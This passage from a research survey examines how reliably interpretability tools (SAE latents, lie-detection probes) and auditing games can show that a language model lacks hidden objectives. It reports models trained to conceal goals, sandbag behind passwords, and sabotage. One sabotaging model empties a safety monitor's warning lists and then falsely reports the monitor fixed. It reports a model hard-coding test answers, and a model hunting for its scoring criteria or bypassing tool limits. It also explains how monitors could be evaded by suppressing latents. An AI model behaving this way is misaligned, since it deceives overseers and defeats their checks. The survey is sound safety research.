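An auditor may also want to know how often a model could be deceiving users without the audit detecting it. If a latent fires on a share p of samples, the probability of no firings in n independent samples is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n samples with no firings, the 95% upper limit on the firing rate is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, for series of more than 30 patients.

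For an auditor with 3,000 silent samples, the limit is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. But this is a limit on how often the latent fires, not on how often the model deceives. If the model deceives on a share d of samples and the latent catches a share s of those, the latent fires on at least d × s of all samples. The limit on deception is therefore

d ≤ 0.001 / s

If the deception latent fires on 80% of deceptive samples (s = 0.8), its failure to fire on any of the 3,000 samples means the model deceives on at most about 0.13% of samples. The limit rises to 1.25% with s = 0.08 and to 10% with s = 0.01. If the dictionary has no latent for deception, s is zero and the 3,000 samples set no limit.

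Medical researchers face the same issue. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly a drug trial looked for side effects before interpreting a report that it found none. A larger sample doesn't solve the problem. *Missing data as data* observes that reports of no burglaries from 99% of a city's residents are better evidence that there were none than reports from 10%, but only if the residents are telling the truth. Similarly, an auditor could run an SAE on every conversation a model has and still miss any deception that the SAE's latents don't respond to.

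The rule also assumes that the samples are independent and come from the situations that matter. If the 3,000 prompts are variations on 60 templates, they may provide little more information than 60 samples, and the limit on firing would be closer to 5%. If the model deceives only after a rare trigger that none of the samples contains, the limit doesn't cover what happens after the trigger. Even a valid limit of 0.1% would allow up to 1,000 firings a day in a service that handles a million conversations daily.

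False alarms raise a similar difficulty for presence claims. To show with 95% confidence that f is below 0.001, an auditor would need about 3,000 independent tests on models without the property, with no false alarms. With 60 such models and no false alarms, the upper limit on f would be 5%, the value the worked example started with before any checks.

The false-positive rate matters most for rare properties. *The First Positive* (2022) considers a condition that affects 1 in 250,000 people. If a test never gives false positives, everyone who tests positive has the condition. If it gives one false positive per 13,000 healthy people, only 4.9% of those who test positive have it. Lowering the test's sensitivity from 100% to 90% reduces that figure only slightly, to 4.5%.

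An auditor therefore shouldn't attach a figure like 98.9% to a real find unless they have measured the false-alarm rate. But an auditor who has repeatedly observed the unsteered model carrying out the harmful behaviour can report that behaviour without first testing thousands of clean models to measure that rate, although they may still be wrong about the objective behind it.

### When a clean result is the stronger evidence

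Kaur argues that critics of safety testing have gone too far in dismissing clean results. The argument concerns benchmarks of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, and compares two hypotheses: the model gives harmful answers at a rate p, or at half that rate. With n independent prompts, the likelihood ratio of a clean result is

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

A benchmark of 520 prompts can help distinguish a model that gives harmful answers at rate p from one that gives them at half that rate. If p is 0.2%, a clean result, with no harmful answers, divides the odds of the higher rate by about 1.7, while exactly one harmful answer multiplies them by only about 1.2. The clean result is stronger evidence because a model with the higher rate would probably have given at least one harmful answer. The two results are equally strong when p is about 0.13%. If p is 0.001%, a clean result barely changes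 the odds, while one harmful answer still nearly doubles them.

Larger benchmarks stop being practical when p is very small. Kaur calculates that even 100,000 prompts could not halve the odds if p were below about 1.4 in 100,000. Getting past this limit requires a procedure that better distinguishes the two hypotheses. If it elicits harm from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, a single failure to elicit harm divides the odds by 9. If it elicits harm from 90% of both, a failure is no evidence, so high sensitivity alone does not make a failure informative.

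These comparisons are about how often a model does something. Kaur separately considers whether a model can produce a harmful output at all. For that question, one reproduced example has a likelihood ratio of 1/ε, where ε is the probability that the procedure falsely reports such an example. The ratio for a clean result stays near 1 if the output is rare. Most audits for hidden objectives are likewise meant to find out whether a model has one at all, because even one rarely used objective would be a serious finding.

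### Instructed and spontaneous lies

All these calculations require a value for s, which auditors have to estimate from examples in which they already know a model is deceiving. Habibzadeh notes that the sensitivity of a medical test depends partly on which patients the researchers studied. The easiest examples to collect for lie detectors come from telling a model to lie, but a model with a hidden objective would lie without being told to.

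In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) compared lies that models were instructed to tell with lies they told spontaneously. Their detector was a linear probe on the middle layer of each of two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Each test gave the model a role and a sensitive fact, such as a security breach, and had a user ask a question to which that fact was relevant.

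They measured performance by AUC (also called AUROC), the probability that the detector scores a lie above an honest answer, where 0.5 is chance. Over all lies, the AUC was 0.94 for the smaller model and 0.98 for the larger one. When they compared each lie only with an honest answer to the same question, the AUC for instructed lies was 0.90 to 1.00, depending on the model and the probe's training data. For spontaneous lies, it was 0.53 to 0.72.

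This gap did not show in the overall figures because few of the lies were spontaneous: 271 of 2,979 for the smaller model and 122 of 2,928 for the larger. At the threshold set for practical use, the detector flagged 9% of the smaller model's spontaneous lies and 2% of the larger model's. Even though nobody was attacking the detector, the 9% sensitivity is close to the 8% in the worked example after an adversary had suppressed nine in ten true firings. With f = 0.05, a silence would lower the probability only from 10% to 9.6%.

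Hollinsworth and colleagues don't take this as strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the lies it missed were subtle. In one case, a company had delivered only 60% of the food it had promised to refugee shelters. The response classed as deceptive contained the claim that the program was meeting 82% of its commitments, but also the fact that the last shipment was 40% short. If many of the missed lies were this mild, the detector's sensitivity to serious spontaneous lies could be higher than 9% or 2%.

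They also found that changes in the data can raise the false-alarm rate. A detector trained on a Qwen model's activations for one dataset wrongly flagged more than 30% of the honest answers in another, at a threshold meant to catch 90% of lies. At those rates, a flag would raise the probability of a lie from 10% to only about 25%. A presence claim based on this detector alone would be weak, again even without an adversary.

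*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) reports better transfer in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. A probe trained on instructed lies reached an AUC of 0.918 on spontaneous ones, compared with 0.981 for a probe trained on spontaneous lies. The spontaneous lies came from scenarios that gave the model an incentive to deceive, and they may have been more blatant than those in the Hollinsworth study. The 0.918 figure also comes from the best-performing choice of tokens for training and testing the probe. When probes trained on instructed lies had to distinguish fabrications, omissions and honest answers, they identified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of omissions.

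An auditor can't judge from AUC alone, even a high one, how much evidence a silence provides. Moustafa and colleagues note that AUC doesn't depend on any particular threshold, whereas a lie detector used in practice has to keep false alarms low. Suppose the scores of lies and honest answers follow two bell curves of equal width, and the AUC is 0.9. A threshold with a false-alarm rate f of 0.05 catches about 57% of lies, but one with f = 0.001 catches only about 10%. Raising the threshold that far makes a firing stronger evidence of a lie, but leaves a silence as almost no evidence of honesty. Checking each firing with a separate method can lower f without losing as many true firings.

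Sensitivity can also improve with better training data. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained more complex probes on 163,016 transcripts covering many kinds of falsehood. In most of these, the conversation showed that the model's statement was false. They then tested the probes on models that denied having a particular hidden goal, a setting where Cooney and colleagues had found probes ineffective. Some of the models had the goal and others didn't, so the same denial could be a lie or the truth. One probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials.

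With those rates, a negative result would lower the probability from 10% to 0.7%, which is much stronger evidence of absence than any negative result in the worked example. But the rates are for probes that read the model's activations directly, not for SAE latents. The researchers also knew which goal to ask about because the models had been given it in training. An auditor of an ordinary model has to guess the goal, and if the guess is wrong, the model can truthfully deny having that goal and the probe would not fire.

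## What hidden-objective audits and auditing games show

In an auditing game, organisers train a flaw into a model, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. Some games also include innocent models, which have no planted flaw. Because the organisers know which flaw, if any, they planted, they can measure how often the auditors' whole procedure succeeds, including guessing what to look for. Most games so far have measured how often auditors find a planted flaw. Few have tested whether auditors can tell that a model has none, and in those few the auditors did not use SAEs.

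### One hidden objective and four teams

Marks and colleagues ran the best-known auditing game in 2025. Four human teams investigated one model, and three found its hidden objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026).

The test model's objective was to get high scores from its reward model, whether or not its answers helped the user. Reward models score a chatbot's answers during training in place of human raters. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later used the same test model, describe how it acquired the objective. Its early training text included invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. These range from harmless ones, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, to harmful ones, such as an aversion to telling users to see a doctor. Later training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases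 and to hide this.

The teams that succeeded used SAEs alongside the training data. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* that the SAE had itself been trained on the invented documents in that data. Its training data therefore contained many examples of a concept that would normally be too rare to get its own latent.

Anthropic researchers later gave the same task to AI agents. A single agent found the objective in 13% of runs, and a group of agents that pooled their findings did so in 42%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the model's own data, but failed with one that was not trained on the invented documents. They therefore worried that the first SAE was little more than a complicated way to search for incriminating text.

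They therefore trained a new SAE on generic text only and gave it to an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. To win, the agent had to establish that the model had learned about its biases as a documented phenomenon. The SAE did not reliably improve the win rate, whatever other tools the agent had. The SAE surfaced latents for single biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea connecting them.

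Agents with natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into sentences, could win the auditing game without any training data, but the results depended on the layer. An autoencoder trained just before the middle of the model produced sentences about reward models, while one trained two thirds of the way through produced sentences about particular biases and never mentioned reward models. An auditor who read only the later layer could have truthfully reported finding no sign of the objective.

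Agents also missed evidence by searching the wrong part of the training data. Agents given only the early training text did better than agents given all of it. Those given all of it mostly searched the later data, apparently because they assumed misalignment starts there, but the invented documents were in the early text.

### A public copy of the test model

Sheshadri and colleagues replicated this work with a similar model, built on Llama 3.3 70B, and released it publicly. After they trained the model to conceal its objective, an automated interrogator almost never elicited a confession, even when the interrogator already knew the objective. They then applied a ready-made SAE that had not been trained on the invented documents. They summed each latent's activation at the start of the assistant's reply across all the prompts in one of the model's training sets, and examined the 20 latents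 with the highest totals.

One of these latents fired on the invented documents and also where the model acted on a bias, for example by giving a country's population in brackets, using needless decimals or recommending a film. This suggests that the model had linked its biases to a common idea, and that an SAE can pick up such a link without special training.

But in the original Llama, the same latent fires mainly on chemistry and other technical text, so an auditor searching labels for hidden aims would have no reason to pick it out. Sheshadri and colleagues knew which biases to look for, and they are unsure whether the latent would have helped a team that didn't.

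An independent researcher has since used the public model to look for signs of concealment. The released data include 3,573 prompts, each with one response that hides the objective and one that admits it. The researcher averaged the model's activations over each response and compared the values of 65,536 latents. After correcting for the number of latents tested, the researcher reports that 43 were more active on the concealing responses, though one of the five listed examples misses the stated threshold. The difference disappeared when the average included the rest of the conversation.

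These latents may track polite evasion more than concealment. Text that strongly activates two of them includes phrases such as "As an AI language model" and "That's an excellent question", which models with nothing to hide also use. When the original Llama read the same responses, one of the latents no longer distinguished them, so it probably acquired this role in training. Others still distinguished them to some extent. The comparison also requires confessions, which an auditor doesn't have when a model conceals its objective.

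### How much SAEs help across 56 models

An auditing game with one hidden objective can't show how well a tool works in general. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, invented citations, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and scepticism about AI regulation. They taught each behaviour in two ways, from example conversations and from invented documents describing it.

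They then trained each model not to confess, again in two ways. The weaker method trained it on answers from which another model had removed any confession. The stronger method, KTO, also used the original confessions as examples of what not to say. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of teaching them and two ways of preventing confessions gives 56 models.

The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in most settings it had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools, for a total of 896 runs per set.

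The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone. The best tools used another model to write many varied prompts for the target. With one of these, which had the target continue plain text outside the chat format, the agent succeeded in 58.0% of runs. SAEs gave little benefit for any of the four types of model.

The SAE tool ran the target on 50 fixed prompts and took the 50 strongest latents for each token at one layer. Another model then removed latents for low-level properties of the text and discarded every token whose latents did not share a theme. The researchers added these filters because the raw output was too long and noisy for an agent to use. If the agent finds nothing suspicious in the filtered output, this shows only that no suspicious latent survived the filters on those 50 prompts.

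The SAE clearly helped in one case, a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE. The tool surfaced latents for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government. The agent then confirmed the lead by questioning the model about AI policy until its bias became clear.

The researchers picked this case as an illustration, though, and three other tools did better on the same model, with 14 or 15 successes. The model was also one of the 12 they used to tune the SAE tool's filter, so the result may overstate how well the tool works on a new model.

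In another case, the relevant latents appeared but the agents still failed. The model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers and presenting it as a complete solution. The SAE showed a latent for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding but never tested for this kind of cheating.

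Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. An audit can be less sensitive than its detector because the auditor also has to draw the right conclusion. If a latent has a sensitivity of 0.34, as in the earlier illustration, and the auditor correctly follows up half of the cases the latent detects, the audit's sensitivity is 0.17.

Success rates were much lower on the models that were hardest to make confess. Averaged over all the tools, the rate was 51.3% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, compared with 22.2% on models that had learned it from conversations and had the stronger training. On the latter models, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points.

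Tools that use activations held up worse, even though the training against confession targeted what the models said. On document-trained models with the weaker training, the five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training, they did worse than chat alone, by 3.5 points on document-trained models and 3.8 on conversation-trained ones, possibly because the agent still has to follow up leads by talking to the model, and a more secretive model reveals less. If so, concealment can weaken presence claims too, by making findings harder to confirm.

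More recently, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, collected unexpected language-model behaviours that nobody had planted and edited the prompts to find out what caused them. Agents with tools for reading activations predicted the results of these edits no better than agents that read only the transcript.

### Secrets the model is not using

A latent can also fail to activate because the auditor's prompts don't lead the model to use its secret. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. They trained three kinds of model to use a secret while denying knowledge of it. One gave hints about a secret word, another followed an encoded instruction in its prompt, and the third tailored its advice to the user's gender. A smaller model acted as the auditor and had to guess the content of the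 secret, given what kind of secret it was.

The researchers chose which latents to show the auditor with a score that favours latents that are active on the prompt but rare in general:

score(f) = a_f × log(1 / d_f)

Here a_f is the latent's average activation on the selected tokens, and d_f is the share of ordinary text on which it fires. With natural logarithms, a latent with an average activation of 2 that fires on one token in a thousand scores about 13.8, while one with an average activation of 5 that fires on half of all tokens scores about 3.5.

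On ordinary requests, information from the SAE improved the auditor's guesses in most settings. To check that the secret was responsible, the researchers repeated the extraction on the original models, which had no secret. The results either didn't help or misled the auditor, except that the original Llama could already decode some of the instructions. The SAE was therefore detecting something specific to the models with secrets. But a simpler method worked better. The researchers wrote the first words of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and let the model finish it. When they asked directly about the secret, this method succeeded more than 90% of the time for two of the three kinds of model.

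SAEs helped less with these direct questions. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse to answer without accessing its secret, so the secret appears in the activations for only some responses. The most obvious question, "What is your secret?", may therefore be a poor test for an absence claim. A request for health advice would be a better test of whether the model knows the user's gender, but the auditor has to suspect that gender matters before choosing it.

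AuditBench contains a similar case, in which the model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. None of the tools that use activations helped the agent find this behaviour, probably because the fixed prompts did not mention Anthropic researchers. When the agent could have the model write the user's side of conversations, it succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the model had learned the behaviour. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, so the agent knew what to test.

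### Can an audit clear an innocent model?

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* tested this directly. One team prepared five models. Cedar and Oak sandbagged by doing badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a hidden password. The other three did not sandbag, but two of them had distracting habits: Baobab overused double negatives, and Maple sometimes switched languages. Yew was a copy of a small Llama model with extra layers that did nothing. To win, the auditors had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to each sandbagger and at most 50% to each of the other models.

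In the first round, the auditors had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and use linear probes for deception. They judged only one of the five models correctly. They put the chance of guilt above 90% for all three innocent models and at 25% for Cedar, which they called "the only model that should be deployed". Cedar had learned to imitate a weaker model so closely that its deliberate mistakes looked like honest ones.

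The probes had correctly pointed to Cedar, but the auditors did not trust them enough to rely on them. The auditors had some reason for doubt, because the probes also fired on Baobab's double negatives, a habit the other team had added in the hope of causing this kind of false alarm.

In a second round, the auditors could also train the models. They trained Cedar on one correct answer, saw its scores rise sharply and raised their estimate for it to 96%. But they lowered their estimate for Oak to 49% and still accused Baobab and Yew. Yew was a padded copy of their trusted reference model. The auditors had expected Yew to be more capable than the reference, so they found its ordinary mistakes suspicious. They probably also exaggerated their estimates to meet the scoring rule.

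The auditors had done better in an easier trial game, where the innocent models had no distracting habits. They cleared all three innocent models, though they caught only one of the two sandbaggers. An audit's false-alarm rate therefore depends on how strangely the innocent models behave, and a new model may behave strangely in ways that nobody planned.

The auditors didn't use SAEs in either game because training one for each model would have taken too long. Once everyone knew the answers, the researchers applied ready-made SAEs to Cedar and Oak. The most active latents included some for programming errors, hedging and refusal. Another latent, for acknowledging that information may be incorrect, was more active on Cedar's tests than on ordinary chat. But it was not among the most active latents, and its activation correlated only weakly with how much Cedar underperformed. Part of the contrast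 also arose because the latent had become less active on ordinary chat.

The researchers did not apply SAEs to the three innocent models, so nobody knows whether SAEs could have cleared them. The one innocent model they examined with SAEs, the original Llama, gives reason to doubt it. Its most active latent on the tests was the refusal latent, the possible false positive mentioned earlier, although the model had refused nothing. The researchers remained "largely divided" on whether SAEs would have helped. The UK's AI Security Institute, in its own summary, calls SAEs and linear probes useful for identifying sandbagging but "fragile and easily confused".

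Auditors did much better in a game with models that made little effort to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work and added two innocent versions. The audit was purely behavioural. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher who carries out Anthropic's real audits had two hours to review the results.

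The researcher identified all five models correctly. One saboteur was asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. It emptied the lists of warning signs that the monitor searched for, then reported that the monitor was fixed. With those lists empty, the monitor would find nothing, whatever the models it watched were doing.

The automated agent's summaries and average scores identified only one of the three saboteurs. The other two had left clear evidence in individual conversations, including statements that they intended to sabotage Anthropic, but those conversations were lost among thousands of others. The researcher found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring conversations. An absence claim based on the automated summaries would have been wrong about two models.

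The auditor judged every model correctly but was much more confident about guilt than about innocence. It put the probability of guilt above 97% for the saboteurs but only at "less than 50%" for the innocent models. If it began at 60%, the true share of saboteurs, rising to 97% would multiply the odds of guilt by more than 20, while falling to just under 50% would divide them by only about 1.5. The innocent models had also raised some suspicion. One of them, acting as a monitor, gave a clearly false report, which the auditor could neither connect to sabotage nor dismiss.

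### What a game can validate

| Test | Flawed models | Innocent models | Concealment by the flawed models | Verdict on the innocent models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 auditing game | 1 | 0 | Trained to hide the objective | – |
| AuditBench | 56 | 0 | Trained not to confess | – |
| Secret-keeping models | 3 kinds | 0 | Trained to deny the secret | – |
| Sandbagging game | 2 | 3 | Trained to imitate a weaker model | All 3 accused, later 2 |
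| Saboteur audit | 3 | 2 | None trained in | Both below 50% |

The first three tests measure only how well auditors find planted flaws. A success shows that an auditor who starts with no knowledge of the flaw can describe it correctly, which supports presence claims that use the same methods. The support is limited because the organisers check the answer against what they planted, while a real auditor has to confirm it in other ways. AuditBench counted a run as a success even if nine of the ten guesses were wrong, so its success rates don't show how often a reported find is true. The agent also had no option to report that it had found nothing, so it would have had to submit ten guesses even for a model with no planted flaw.

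Failed audits tell us more about absence claims than successful ones do. Cedar shows that a careful audit can wrongly clear a model. The success rates in AuditBench also imply high miss rates, averaging 78% on the hardest models. If an agent with that miss rate could answer "nothing found" and never raised a false alarm, that answer would lower a 10% prior probability of a hidden objective only to about 8%.

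A game can support an absence claim only if it includes innocent models, allows a verdict of "nothing found", and measures how often auditors give that verdict to flawed models that have learned to conceal their flaws. The sandbagging game and the saboteur audit both included innocent models and let auditors assign a low probability of guilt. But the saboteurs were not trained in concealment, and the rules of the sandbagging game barred the organisers from training models against detectors that read activations, so neither game measured how well an audit works when training has suppressed the latents it relies on. Across the five tests, no auditor who didn't know the answer used an SAE to decide whether a model was innocent.

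The number of different behaviours matters more than the number of runs. AuditBench has 896 runs per set of tools but only 14 behaviours, and repeated runs on one model mainly show how much the agent's results vary by chance. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* gives no statistical guarantees for a similar reason, as it had only ten models across both games and one team of auditors.

It is also hard to make a model that is certain to have no hidden behaviours, because organisers know what they planted but not what else the training did. When Sheshadri and colleagues scanned 11,060 transcripts from AuditBench, they found that in about 20% of them the model had continued past its answer and written the user's next message. They traced this to an error in the training data, corrected it and repeated their experiments. An auditor who had reported this behaviour would have described the model accurately,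 but the report would have counted as wrong under the game's rules.

Absence was also hard to establish in the sandbagging game. Its organisers barred any innocent model whose scores had dropped by more than five percentage points in training because, even though they had built the models themselves, they couldn't verify that the model had lost the ability rather than hidden it.

Miss rates from games may also not apply to real models. Planted flaws may be easier to find, because narrow training can leave unusually clear traces in the activations. In an early version of their experiment, Cywiński and colleagues trained two of their three kinds of model without unrelated conversations. Methods that read activations then worked unrealistically well on the models with a secret word, so they added ten times as much ordinary chat to the training data. But some real flaws could be easier to find.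 Cedar had learned its behaviour directly and did not need to reason about it, while a model that had to work out when to underperform might reveal its plan in its written reasoning.

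## Negative evidence in safety cases and system cards

Before releasing a model, a developer has to weigh audit results with everything else it knows about the risks. It can do this in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument a developer could make. It could argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would stop it, that it is trustworthy even though it could do harm, or, for much more powerful systems, that credible AI advisers judge it safe. Silent latents would mainly support the trustworthiness argument, as evidence that a capable model isn't planning anything harmful.

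### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

A safety case starts from a claim, such as "this model will not sabotage its developer's code". Evidence is an observation, such as a test result, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. A defeater is a finding that would undo one of these steps. A small case built on silent latents might look like this:

- **Claim:** The model will not sabotage its developer's code.
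- **Argument:** Sabotage requires a plan to deceive the developer, and any such plan would make at least one of 40 chosen latents fire.
- **Evidence:** None of the 40 latents fired in 10,000 coding sessions.

A log of the model sabotaging code would defeat the claim directly. Other defeaters undermine the argument without making its evidence false. For example, if the dictionary has no latent for planning to deceive, the finding that none of the 40 latents fired is still true but no longer supports the claim. Absorption, misleading labels and adversarial tokens can defeat the argument in the same way.

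In a safety case, a confirmed presence claim is therefore a defeater, and one may be enough to stop a release. An absence claim is supporting evidence, and its value depends on how well the developer can answer the defeaters. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) uses Assurance 2.0, a method that calls for enough confidence that no credible doubt could change the conclusion. If doubts remain, the developer has to assess and disclose the risk they pose, and someone has to accept it.

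### Grosse's interpretability sketch

Roger Grosse of Anthropic outlined a safety case based on SAEs in *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (2024). ASL-4 is a level in Anthropic's risk scale for models that might enable catastrophic misuse or do AI research autonomously. The post presents its sketches as hypothetical examples and states that none of them fully deals with the risk of sabotage. The interpretability sketch has three main steps:

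1. **Find features of high concern**, such as an intent to carry out a harmful plan. Developers train a dictionary, label its latents automatically and look for latents that fire when they instruct or perturb the model to misbehave. They also ablate candidate features in model organisms, which are models that researchers have deliberately made misaligned. If the ablation prevents the bad behaviour, they count the feature as a cause of it.
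2. **Monitor these features** whenever the model is in use, inside or outside the company, and examine any session that triggers the monitor.
3. **Withdraw the model** if the features fire more than a handful of times, and go back to a weaker one.

The withdrawal rule applies when the monitor fires, but the decision to keep the model running relies on the monitor not firing. The sketch includes the claim that the model can't sabotage the organisation or undermine oversight without triggering the monitor. For that claim to hold, the monitor's sensitivity must be close to 1, even for kinds of sabotage that nobody has observed yet.

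The sketch also relies on negative results in its supporting tests. Developers steer features to check whether the model behaves differently when it believes it is being tested. If they see no difference, that result is only as reliable as the steering. The sketch also assumes that a model couldn't work out how to alter its own activations without feedback, and notes that a real safety case would have to justify this. One commenter proposed testing this directly by asking models to write a travel guide to San Francisco while activating their Golden Gate Bridge feature as little as possible, and seeing whether larger models do this better.

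Another commenter questioned whether ablation could show that a feature is necessary for sabotage. It can show that the feature mattered in the model organisms researchers tested, but a different combination of features, or a mechanism that isn't a feature at all, might produce sabotage in another model. A third commenter replied that they would be more than 80% confident that a single feature would catch any particular attempt if it were necessary for every act of sabotage in a diverse and realistic set of model organisms, and if researchers had found it with little tuning on those cases. They thought such a feature was unlikely to exist.

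Even if it did, the absence of an alert from a monitor with 80% sensitivity would lower a 10% probability of sabotage only to about 2.2%. Longer monitoring might add little if the dictionary lacks the right latent, as in the earlier example.

To measure sensitivity, the sketch proposes auditing games with model organisms that a red team has built to evade detection. Testing only a few such models would leave the monitor's sensitivity very uncertain. If the monitor catches three out of three, its true miss rate could still be as high as 63% at the 95% confidence level, because a monitor with that miss rate has a 5% chance (0.37³) of catching all three. This calculation also assumes that the three models resemble the ones developers will face.

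### Features too rare to learn

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, an interpretability researcher, asked how developers would find features of high concern. The withdrawal rule works only if these features almost never fire in harmless use, because otherwise the rule would remove harmless models. But dictionaries generally learn only the features that occur in their training text, so they may miss features that are rare enough for the rule to use.

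As a rough calculation, suppose a model processes 10 billion tokens in normal use and the rule tolerates five firings. The feature can then occur at most once per 2 billion tokens on average. By Templeton and colleagues' estimate, a dictionary trained on similar text would need about 2 billion working latents for an even chance of including it. That is more than 150 times the 12 million in their largest dictionary.

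To obtain examples, Goldowsky-Dill suggested that developers train the dictionary on the model as it was before safety training, or on transcripts of harmful behaviour that the model did not write itself. They could also prompt or perturb the model to behave badly. Prompting probably wouldn't be enough for the most serious actions, because a safe model should refuse those even when instructed to carry them out.

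All these methods assume that a feature learned in one setting will also fire when the deployed model misbehaves of its own accord. Goldowsky-Dill thought that developers might gather enough evidence to consider this likely, but would struggle to become highly confident. They would need realistic model organisms to test it. Models trained on poisoned data seem feasible to build, but realistic schemers, which hide their aims from their developers, would be hard to make. Developers could instead wait to catch a real schemer and study it, but he called this a risky game.

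He was more hopeful about features that are worrying only in some contexts. A model may lie harmlessly when it plays a dishonest car salesman, and a dictionary could learn a deception feature from such cases. The feature might then fire when the model gives false assurances about code in which it has hidden a flaw. DeLeeuw and colleagues' finding that deception latents can fail to fire when a model lies is a reason to test this before relying on it.

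The reply was that finding features of high concern is indeed an open problem and may not be possible. Perhaps no single feature indicates harmful intent reliably enough, but a combination might. For example, the monitor could raise an alarm when a feature for intending a harmful plan is active but features for attributing thoughts to a fictional character are not.

This rule would reduce false alarms from fiction, but it would also require that no fiction latent fires before an alarm is raised. An adversary could then avoid detection by suppressing the intent latent or by triggering a fiction latent. Each exception that developers add to make firings more trustworthy also creates another way for a real case to go unreported.

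### What Anthropic's system card reports

A system card is a document in which a developer describes a model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model released only to selected partners, shows how a leading developer uses SAE evidence. Anthropic trained an SAE on a snapshot of the model from post-training, at one layer about two thirds of the way through the model. Post-training is the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

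The company used this SAE to monitor transcripts from reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards. It had not done this at such a scale before. The monitoring worked as follows:

1. An automated pipeline wrote contrasting pairs of texts and used them to find latents for chosen concepts, including deception, reward hacking, unsafe behaviour, distress and awareness of being tested. Researchers added notable latents they had come across in other investigations.
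2. They regularly sampled transcripts and recorded each latent's highest activation. They flagged a transcript if this value was in the top 1% relative to a reference set.
3. A Claude model grouped the flagged transcripts. The researchers discarded groups in which the latent had fired for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading about the concept or writing fiction.
4. They reviewed the most worrying groups by hand.

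The card gives three examples of the results. A latent for strategic manipulation fired while the model searched a file system for its scoring criteria, which it eventually found. Latents for stealthy investigation and security bypass fired when the model lacked the tools for a web browser task and opened another application to run commands directly. A latent for guilt over wrongdoing fired when the model had to delete files without a deletion tool and emptied them instead. A bug had removed the tool, and the model's solution was valid, but Anthropic worried that rewarding the solution could teach the model to ignore restrictions it internally represents as moral.

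All three are presence claims, and the transcripts support them to different degrees. Anyone reading the transcripts can see that the model looked for the scoring criteria, but the claim that it represented its workaround as shameful depends much more on the latent's label.

Transcripts that the pipeline didn't flag are harder to interpret. The threshold is relative, so each latent flags about 1% of transcripts similar to the reference set, however well or badly the model behaves. If Anthropic monitored 50 latents that fired independently, about 39% of ordinary transcripts would get at least one flag. The filters make the output manageable, but they may also remove real cases. The card's account of the pipeline includes no miss rate, so it doesn't justify treating an unflagged transcript as clean.

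Anthropic also investigated why early versions of the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to complete a task. Latents that suggested the model recognised an action as unsafe or against the rules were often active during these actions. The researchers calculated which latents influenced the output and tested their findings by steering. Latents for transgression made the behaviour more likely in some contexts and less likely in others, where they seem to have made the rule-breaking more salient and led the model to be cautious or refuse.

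When a latent for transgression suppresses rule-breaking, its inactivity could mean that the model is about to break a rule without representing the act as a transgression. An auditor who found the inactivity reassuring would then mistake evidence of risk for evidence of safety.

The card states that the researchers studied various early versions of the model, so the behaviours they describe may not be representative of the final one. They also used a tool that translates activations into sentences. They warn that its output can contain invented details, but they treat a concept as solidly supported if it appears there consistently. Anthropic writes that it never used latents as a direct training signal, but it did sometimes fix training problems that the monitoring had revealed. Training was therefore not wholly independent of the latents, although this is much weaker pressure than a penalty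 for each firing.

### What the risk report relies on

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published on the same day, assesses whether Claude Mythos Preview might take harmful actions on its own and concludes that the risk is "very low, but higher than for previous models". It examines six ways the model could cause serious harm, such as planting flaws in code or copying itself to an outside server. It does not list a latent's failure to activate among the factors that reduce the risk for any of the six.

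Evidence from the model's internals has a small role in the report. Anthropic says it is "further reassured by the limited amount" of interpretability work it has done on earlier models. This is the closest the report comes to an absence claim from interpretability, and it only supplements an argument about how those models behaved in use.

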